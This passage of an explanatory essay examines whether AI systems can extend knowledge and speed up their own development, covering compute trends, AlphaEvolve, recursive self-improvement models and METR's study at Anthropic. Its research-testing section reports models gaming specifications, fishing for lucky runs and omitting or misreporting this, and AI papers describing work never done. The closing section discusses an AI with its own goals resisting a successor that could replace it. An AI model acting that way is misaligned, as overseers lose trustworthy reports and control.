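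The frozen model also had help, contributing mathematical ideas over months of work with an expert and a proof checker. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that in one step Claude suggested how long to make a chain of "theta lifts", a construction used in the argument.

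It can be hard to tell where an idea came from. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with Alpöge, said OpenAI had reached its answer using the approach the two of them were pursuing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that some people accused the company of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, an accusation OpenAI strongly denies. If people supplied the central idea, the result is better evidence about a model's reasoning than about its ability to form concepts.

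In all these cases, people also supplied the question. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But he says that interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that an AI's theory would also need observations to support it, just as a human's would, because even a flawless theory may describe some other universe.

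### Learning unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That test used the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects the model to the games. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the context window, the model scored 99.9%. Difficulty keeping track of what the model had already found out apparently explains much of what had looked like an inability to learn new rules.

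A model that discovers the rules of a new game has learned something its training data did not contain, although it learned this from new information it received. The test is weaker evidence about whether models can form new concepts, because a game can have unfamiliar rules and still consist of familiar things such as shapes, movements and obstacles. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Zenil and his team also tested how well models find the pattern behind short sequences, and according to Nautilus, some newer models did worse than older ones.

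A model can also score low for a reason other than the one researchers suspect. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt contained a complete method for solving the puzzle. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as they approached that point. Many readers took the paper as proof that language models do not really reason.

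The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 disks take 32,767. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it will solve the 10-disk puzzle in 36% of attempts and the 15-disk puzzle practically never. Its accuracy would collapse even if it understood the rules. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen replied that the models had also run out of room to write their answers, and that some of the original paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a program to print the moves, the models did well.

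Lawsen's reply did not explain why the written method had helped so little, but Meyerson and colleagues later found a way around the problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), they divided the 20-disk puzzle into single moves and had several model runs vote on each one. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The Apple experiment had found a reasoning limit in models working alone, and a surrounding program removed that limit for this puzzle.

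### Does recombination count?

The proof of Erdős's problem is correct, other mathematicians have used it, and it was not in the training data. It adds no information in the strict sense, just as the factors of a large number add none to the number itself. Whether it goes beyond the concept limit depends on when a combination of old concepts counts as a new concept.

The history of primitive sets suggests that there is no sharp boundary between combining known ideas and forming a new one. In the 1930s, Erdős found a simpler proof of a theorem about the divisors of numbers, and his method happened to use primitive sets, in which no member divides another. Alexeev and colleagues recount that other people then gave these sets a general definition and began to study them for their own sake. The definition needs only sets and division, and it became a concept because people noticed that this combination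 was worth naming. Something similar happened in 2026, but this time the model produced the combination and the human authors recognized the general method in it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Neither prediction depends on whether the proof contains a new concept.

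If recombining existing ideas doesn't count as extending knowledge, the first premise of the inability argument may still hold despite what happened in mathematics in 2026. But under that definition the other premises become much harder to defend, because their supporters would have to show that finding a better training method, forming a new goal or breaking into a computer system requires a concept that nobody can build from existing ones.

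## Can capabilities rise without the model discovering anything?

The second premise of the inability argument is that a model would have to extend its knowledge to improve itself, but successive models have improved for years without meeting that condition. Similarly, a printed encyclopaedia cannot learn, but its tenth edition may contain far more than its first because people kept adding to it. *Trends in AI*, updated by the research organization Epoch AI in November 2026, tracks an index that combines the results of many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, the two leading models were only 2 points apart in September 2026. Each record came from a new model with new weights, not from an old one that had kept learning after its release.

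### Bigger computers and better methods

Epoch AI attributes most of this progress to scale. It estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Developers use more and better chips and run them for longer. Larger training runs also use more data, which adds new information from the people who wrote the texts or recorded the measurements.

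Computation itself brings in no facts, but it lets training extract more from the same data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much this is worth. They placed 179 models on a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and described a model's capability C as

C = k × log F + b

where F is the number of calculations used in training and b reflects the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Ten times as much computation therefore adds about 0.39, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, without a new idea from anyone.

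Better methods raise b. Here the new information comes from researchers, who try changes and keep those that work. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.3 a year, so developers needed only about a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability a year later.

Developers multiply growth in training compute by growth in efficiency to get growth in "effective compute". Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the idea in a video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed. If a new method makes training four times as efficient, 100 units of computing power can produce a model that would previously have needed 400. If training compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold each year, or 225-fold in two years.

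The figure for efficiency is much less certain than the one for compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* arrives at a low estimate by holding the amount of data and model size fixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much compute it took to predict text with a given accuracy between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the cost of running models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware, so it measures something slightly different. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached, which is easier if they can learn from the earlier models' answers.

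| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute, if training compute grows 5× |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8× | 14× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 15× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 30× |
| MIRI | 60× | 300× |

Even the individual estimates are imprecise. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give a 90% interval that corresponds to 1.5 to 64 times a year, and Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. The second range is wide mainly because k is uncertain. If a model gains less from extra computation, more of its progress must come from better methods.

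Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the total came from methods that save more as training runs get larger. For example, a method might save half the computation in a small run and nine tenths in a large one. A developer who moved from small to large runs would then see a fivefold gain in efficiency, though only the budget had changed. If this is typical, efficiency would grow more slowly once compute stopped growing, and progress has depended even less on new ideas than the usual figures suggest.

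Growth in compute could slow within a few years. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, the point at which extending them further stops making economic sense. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, and that share can't keep growing indefinitely. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If a company's training compute grew only that fast, its effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year instead of 15, still assuming that efficiency triples each year.

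### Verdicts, teachers and tools

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the new information comes from the verifier's results. A test suite that passes or fails a program provides at most one bit of information per attempt. It provides the full bit if the model succeeds half the time, but only about a hundredth of a bit on average if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The resulting model is more useful than its predecessor, whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

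Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. All the new information comes from the teacher, so the student can improve greatly without discovering anything, but imitation alone won't make it better than its teacher. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because a student benefits from computation that someone else has already done.

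Spending more computation on each question can raise a model's accuracy without adding outside information. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. If it answers each question 25 times and a program picks the majority answer, the result is right about 85% of the time. On questions where the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to about 15%. A developer could train the next model to give the majority answer at the first attempt. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought, use extra computation more flexibly. Since they appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer on some tests.

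Tools such as search engines and laboratory instruments supply new information while the model is in use, and the developer can save that information to train the next model.

### Search without understanding

In all these cases, someone or something still has to find the better methods, but can do so without understanding why they work.

A lock with 20 dials numbered 0 to 9 has 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to try. But suppose the lock displays how many dials are set correctly. A program could turn a random dial to a random new digit and keep the change only if the number of correct dials went up. Starting with every dial wrong, it would open the lock after about 650 tries on average. The program contains no information about locks, and all its information about the combination comes from the display.

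Natural selection works in a similar way. Copying errors randomly change the DNA of some bacteria. An antibiotic kills most of the colony, and the survivors pass on any change that protected them. After enough generations, the colony can resist the drug, although nothing in the process understands chemistry.

Google DeepMind built two systems that apply this method to computer programs, with a language model proposing the changes. FunSearch came first and could improve a single function of up to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor, which can work on hundreds of lines. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, say its cycle "mimics natural selection". A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

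1. It picks a successful program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. A language model reads these programs and their scores and writes a change to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. The database stores the new version with its score.

The language model's weights do not change during the search. The system stores its results in the database, so a frozen model can take part in a process that accumulates them.

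AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found one that takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a general method with fewer that also worked on larger grids by dividing them into blocks. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the ordinary ones. The saving repeats each time a grid is divided, so for 4,096 × 4,096 grids, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

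### How much the language model contributes

Unlike the blind search on the lock, AlphaEvolve's search uses a language model with extensive knowledge of programming and mathematics. FunSearch used small models and needed millions of proposals, and larger models did not help it. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals and works better with stronger models. AlphaEvolve also did much worse when Novikov and colleagues made the model start from the original program every time, so both the model's suggestions and the accumulation of earlier results matter.

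The model's judgment shapes the proposals, but the scoring program usually determines which ones are kept. A wrong idea therefore wastes little more than the time needed to test it. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematical and programming tasks. The most common type of change was an adjustment to a number in the code. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the program's ancestry. In 13 of 15 cases, a standard tuning procedure applied to a program from partway through a run matched or beat the run's final result with only 24 tests. A language model chose which numbers to tune but took no part in the search that followed.

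Changes that brought in software libraries written by other people were the most likely to help, though the automatic labelling was unreliable for this type. New program structures also helped more often than average but were much rarer than adjustments to numbers. Much of the improvement in these runs therefore required little insight, though a language model supplied the starting points for the tuning.

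This kind of search also finds whatever scores well on the test, even if that is not what people want. In programming contests, two of the four systems often produced programs that did better on the public tests but worse on hidden ones. Good tests take human work, and according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Their choices are another source of information from outside the model.

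The method no longer depends on one company's models. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built CodeEvolve, an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on AI development. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which made that calculation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so a model helped speed up the training of its successors without learning anything lasting itself. The effect was small, as it would take about 110 such improvements to cut training time to a third of its original length.

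### Many services instead of one agent

Years before AlphaEvolve, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described how AI could improve AI without any system improving itself. AI research and development consists of many tasks, such as designing a network, preparing data and testing the result. In Drexler's model, called Comprehensive AI Services, developers can automate these tasks one by one with separate services, each with a limited job. Better services then speed up the development of the next ones, so the technology improves recursively. People can guide and monitor this work without carrying out every step.

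Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. A translation service can be excellent at translating without learning anything from the texts it translates. Its developers can pool the experience of all its copies and use it to train a better version.

A common objection is that a single general agent would outperform a collection of specialists, so companies would build the agent. Specialists lose information when they hand work to each other, and someone has to define each job in advance. An agent that understands both the software and the chips can trace a problem from one to the other.

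The AI models companies have built since 2019 largely support this objection. The leading developers sell general models that can write software, analyse data and run experiments. In the investor video, Brown said that moving to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Anthropic's model Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. This is a company's account of its own product, given while it was trying to sell shares, but Drexler expected this kind of job to be divided among many services.

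Drexler seems to have been wrong about how specialized the workers would be, but right that AI can speed up its own development without a self-modifying agent. AlphaEvolve uses a general model, but for a limited task with a fixed score, and people decide whether to adopt the result. Mythos adapted Claude to new chips without having to change its own weights. In both cases the improvement went into the software and hardware around the model, where later models can benefit from it. Drexler still saw risks, including that bad actors could use such services and that the services could make it easier to build dangerous agents.

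### When a later model lacks the limit

A search like AlphaEvolve's could also change the design of AI models. Novikov and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that trains a network to recognize images. The language model can rewrite the network's layers and training method, and each version is scored on how well the trained network performs. In principle, developers could do the same with the design of a language model, scoring each version on how well it retains and builds on new knowledge. Nobody would need to understand why a version scored well, and the model that proposed it would not need to be able to learn in this way itself.

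In practice, this would be difficult. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computation to test a candidate, whereas training a leading language model takes months on a huge number of chips. Small trials need less computation, but if Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are right, such trials will understate the benefit of methods that mainly help at large scale. There is also no reliable automatic score for the concept limit.

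Researchers can also look for a better design themselves, as LeCun and Misra want them to. Later models can become more capable even if they all share an earlier model's limit. If people or a search find a design without that limit, the first premise will no longer be true of the next model.

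## Does AI research done by AI sustain itself?

AI systems already help build their successors, but they can do so in three different ways. AI can speed up human researchers, for instance by writing their code. It can run the research by choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Or AI research can sustain itself, meaning that progress would continue at the same pace even if nobody added researchers or chips.

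Progress in a fully automated AI laboratory could slow to a halt, although I. J. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Suppose the laboratory improves its AI by 10 points, the improved AI finds another 5, the next one 2.5, and so on. The total gain never exceeds 20 points, even though the laboratory never needs a person. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore separate the question of whether AI can do the research from whether the resulting progress sustains itself.

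### When a loop sustains itself

If each gain causes a further gain g times its size, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

times the first gain, as long as g is below 1. With g = 0.2 the total is 1.25, with g = 0.5 it is 2, and with g = 0.9 it is 10. In all these cases the loop only amplifies what people put in, and when they stop adding to it, growth dies down. At g = 1, every round adds as much as the one before, so growth continues by itself. Above 1, it accelerates.

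Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI testing organization METR, estimate the strength of the real loop as a product of three numbers:

g = (return to research) × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency)

The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and the chips they use for experiments. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this number at 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and put the last number at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For g to reach 1, each additional point must raise research effort by about 15%.

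Suppose researchers triple efficiency and gain those 7 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort nearly triples, about enough to triple efficiency again. If each point adds only 9%, effort rises 1.85-fold, so efficiency rises 1.85-fold in the next round and 1.4-fold in the round after that.

The 9% is their rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The table applies their formula to other values.

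| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | g | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.6% | 0.16 | 6.1× |
| 2× | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6× |
| 4× | 9.1% | 0.56 | 1.8× |
| 12× | 16.8% | 1.01 | It already sustains itself |

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts g at 0.1 to 0.2. This looks far more pessimistic than the 9% calculation, though much of the difference may come from what counts as effort. Making engineers faster does not give them more chips for their experiments. If human work makes up a third of research effort and everyone becomes four times as productive, effort rises only about 1.6-fold, which is close to the first row of the table and within Naam's range.

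These figures are also averages over a period in which the models changed greatly. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but might soon.

Another model of the loop, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), uses a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The speed of progress alone doesn't show which side of 1 the system is on. A loop with a reproduction number of 0.5 eventually doubles the effect of outside efforts and then adds nothing more, while a loop at 1 doubles it after one round of feedback and keeps adding to it.

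### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed measurements come from METR, where a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined the test scores of released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

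The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on the choice of data. Lorica gives 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

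The acceleration is hard to see from the public models alone. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they would also fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks only the unreleased models rule this out.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution still came from helping people, who remained in control of the research. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

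Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word on the point that matters most for what happens next.

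When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. METR's result is closer to Anthropic's when only AI's contribution is counted. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. A doubling due to AI alone is within METR's margin of error but above its central estimate.

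The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had criticized the company's February report, partly for missing that AI could speed up research substantially before it could take over the whole process.

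### What the other numbers measure

The employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, doubling research effort would make the loop self-sustaining if the newer model scored no more than 4.5 points above the older one. If human work is only a third of research effort, the limit drops to 1.5 points. So the employees' answers, taken literally, don't settle whether the loop would sustain itself.

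There is little reason to take these estimates literally, because they came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack, and people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without help. In its May review, METR judged that a similar survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Counting code avoids the problem of memory but has other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the count measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

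Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and half deciding what to write. If AI writes the code instantly but each piece needs as much thought as before, she can produce only twice as much. To produce eight times as much, the thinking must also get faster, or the additional code must need less thought. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In an example of the second possibility, a participant in the discussion of Kwa's model said his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

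Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead measures who leads the work. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Even if they are right, the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much of the progress is due to Claude. If AI completely relieved people of a quarter of their tasks and nothing else changed, the rest would still take about three quarters of the time, so research would go about a third faster. And if Claude led mostly routine tasks, its share could rise a lot without Claude leading the decisions that determine which model comes next.

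### Original research with a known answer

Giving AI a whole project is a more direct test of whether it can run research, but the result is hard to judge because nobody knows in advance what a good answer to an open question looks like. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, addressed this problem with "shadow evaluations". They gave AI the questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The AI could not look up the findings, and the researchers who wrote the papers could judge its work because they had thought about the questions for months.

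An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received one of the research questions, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. It handled all the engineering by itself, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two projects are a small sample, and people who have spent months on one answer may be hard to persuade of another, but the models did not fail for lack of programming skill.

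*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, describes a test with a numerical target. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

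Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Correcting for the extra time reduces the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best one. If a change has no effect, and chance moves each run's score by about one point in either direction, the best of ten runs will on average look 1.5 points better. Fable 5 described its repetitions as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

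Models seem to do better on tasks with a clear score that they can check quickly. One such task is to minimize the time it takes to train a network on a single chip to recognize small images with 94% accuracy. The same skill at raising a score helps a model both do well at the task and exploit its wording. Fable did both, according to the title of one account, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art", meaning the best result so far).

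### Knowledge, judgment or persistence

According to the inability argument, these failures come from missing knowledge, and Epoch AI's test allows a partial check. While the researchers were finishing their work, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging it. So knowledge probably helped, though Astra was also a stronger model. But neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original result. Fable 5 did not match it even when given the full text of the paper, so its failure was not due to lacking a description of the method.

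Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. The method works, so the fault must have been in the implementation or the settings. Experienced researchers develop a sense for whether a bad result comes from a wrong idea or a bug in the code, and persevere or give up accordingly. This sense is part of what Byrnes calls discernment, the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones without outside evidence.

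Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found similar weaknesses in other sciences. Inc. Russia reports that they gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The systems had powerful computers, internet access, no time limit and up to five restarts. Of the 135 papers they produced, 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because the systems described work they had not done. Some papers quoted figures that contradicted the systems' own logs. Two of the most common faults were weak self-checking and recording a problem without solving it.

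More time did not seem to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra, which came first, took a median of 1.3 hours. But these are different models, so the comparison does not show how Astra would have done with 19 hours. Astra also judged the contest, so its win may reflect bias. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but with only about two thirds of its verdicts on quality.

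Together, the tests suggest that poor judgment of their own work holds the models back more than missing facts or a lack of time. Dishonesty is also part of the problem, since a model that knowingly reports a lucky run misleads its reader despite having judged the run correctly. Both problems mean that people have to check everything. If an AI does a week's work in an hour but a person needs two days to verify it, the team waits about two days for the result.

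How long this will last is uncertain. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Newer models have since come out, but in November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Friction in the loop

Even good research has to pass through several stages before it improves the next model. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, calls the process "lossy" self-improvement because friction uses up part of every gain. For example, if a new idea loses a fifth of its value at each of four stages (a small experiment, a larger one, the final training run and the move to everyday use), only 41% of the original gain is left to help with the next round.

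AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model consists of two steps that each take 50 units of resources, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55, but cutting it to a tenth again reduces the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because the loop may appear to sustain itself for a while before the unimproved step limits further progress. A spurt also ends when a method approaches its own limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

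Computing power could become such a limit, because researchers learn which ideas work mainly by running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the project's speed. Gundlach and colleagues' work on efficiency also suggests that some better methods may show their benefits only in larger training runs. An automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might discover such methods but have too few chips to benefit from them. But researchers may have found methods of this kind because they expected their supply of chips to keep growing, and a laboratory that expected no growth could look for methods that work at its own scale.

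METR's finding of no significant bottleneck does not contradict this, since Anthropic's supply of chips is not fixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the company's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train better models. This economic loop is slower than the software loop, but it can loosen the limits on the software loop. It also depends on people outside the laboratory. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

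Data are harder to assess. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what looks like progress in methods is progress in data. Better filtering of old text brings a mostly one-time gain. Developers can keep building new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them, but each task needs a reliable verifier. Ho and colleagues, who studied training methods, are more hopeful. They conclude that most advances let developers get more out of the same data.

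AI research done by AI could therefore speed up progress a lot in some fields and only a little in others. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI might improve faster and faster at tasks like optimizing code and proving theorems without getting much better at work that is hard to check. That would still be a major change, since breaking into systems also depends on code. The gains might also spread to work that is hard to check, because a search for higher benchmark scores could lead to a way for models to retain what they learn, which would help with everything else.

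### Is science already such a loop?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that the world already contains recursively self-improving systems, without their causing an intelligence explosion. Science, for example, produces instruments and theories that help scientists produce more science. Yet Chollet saw roughly steady progress despite a huge increase in people and money, because easy discoveries come first and researchers in a growing field need more time to keep up with one another. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain can do little without a body, an education and a civilization, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

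Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the same year that humans and chimpanzees live on the same planet, and a modest difference between their brains is why only humans have reached the Moon. Surroundings matter, he argued, but a better mind can do far more with them. He also thought that Chollet's examples lacked the decisive step, because science has improved scientists' tools but not their brains, whereas AI research improves the system that does the thinking.

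The equation of Cunningham and colleagues supports part of Chollet's argument and part of Yudkowsky's. Without AI, the only feedback runs from existing methods to new ones, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below the strength that would sustain growth, as Chollet would expect. AI adds the feedback that Yudkowsky had in mind, from better methods to more capable researchers. The total may still stay below 1, but the lack of an explosion in the past does not guarantee that it will. Chollet's argument from history is weakest on the effect of this new feedback, and Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees gives no estimate of its strength.

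### Would an AI want a better successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI with goals of its own would also have reason not to build a more capable successor until it knew how to pass those goals on. Otherwise the successor might want something else, and get in its creator's way or replace it. People usually fear advanced AI for the same reason, since they do not know how to make a more capable system share their goals.

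Salib argues that an AI would weigh the benefit of improving itself against the risk of losing its goal altogether. Many people instead expect an AI to seek improvement, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib's AI might still accept improvements that clearly wouldn't change its goals, such as faster chips or better notes. It might also learn how to pass on its goals before people learn how to pass on theirs, and then it would no longer have this reason to avoid improving itself.

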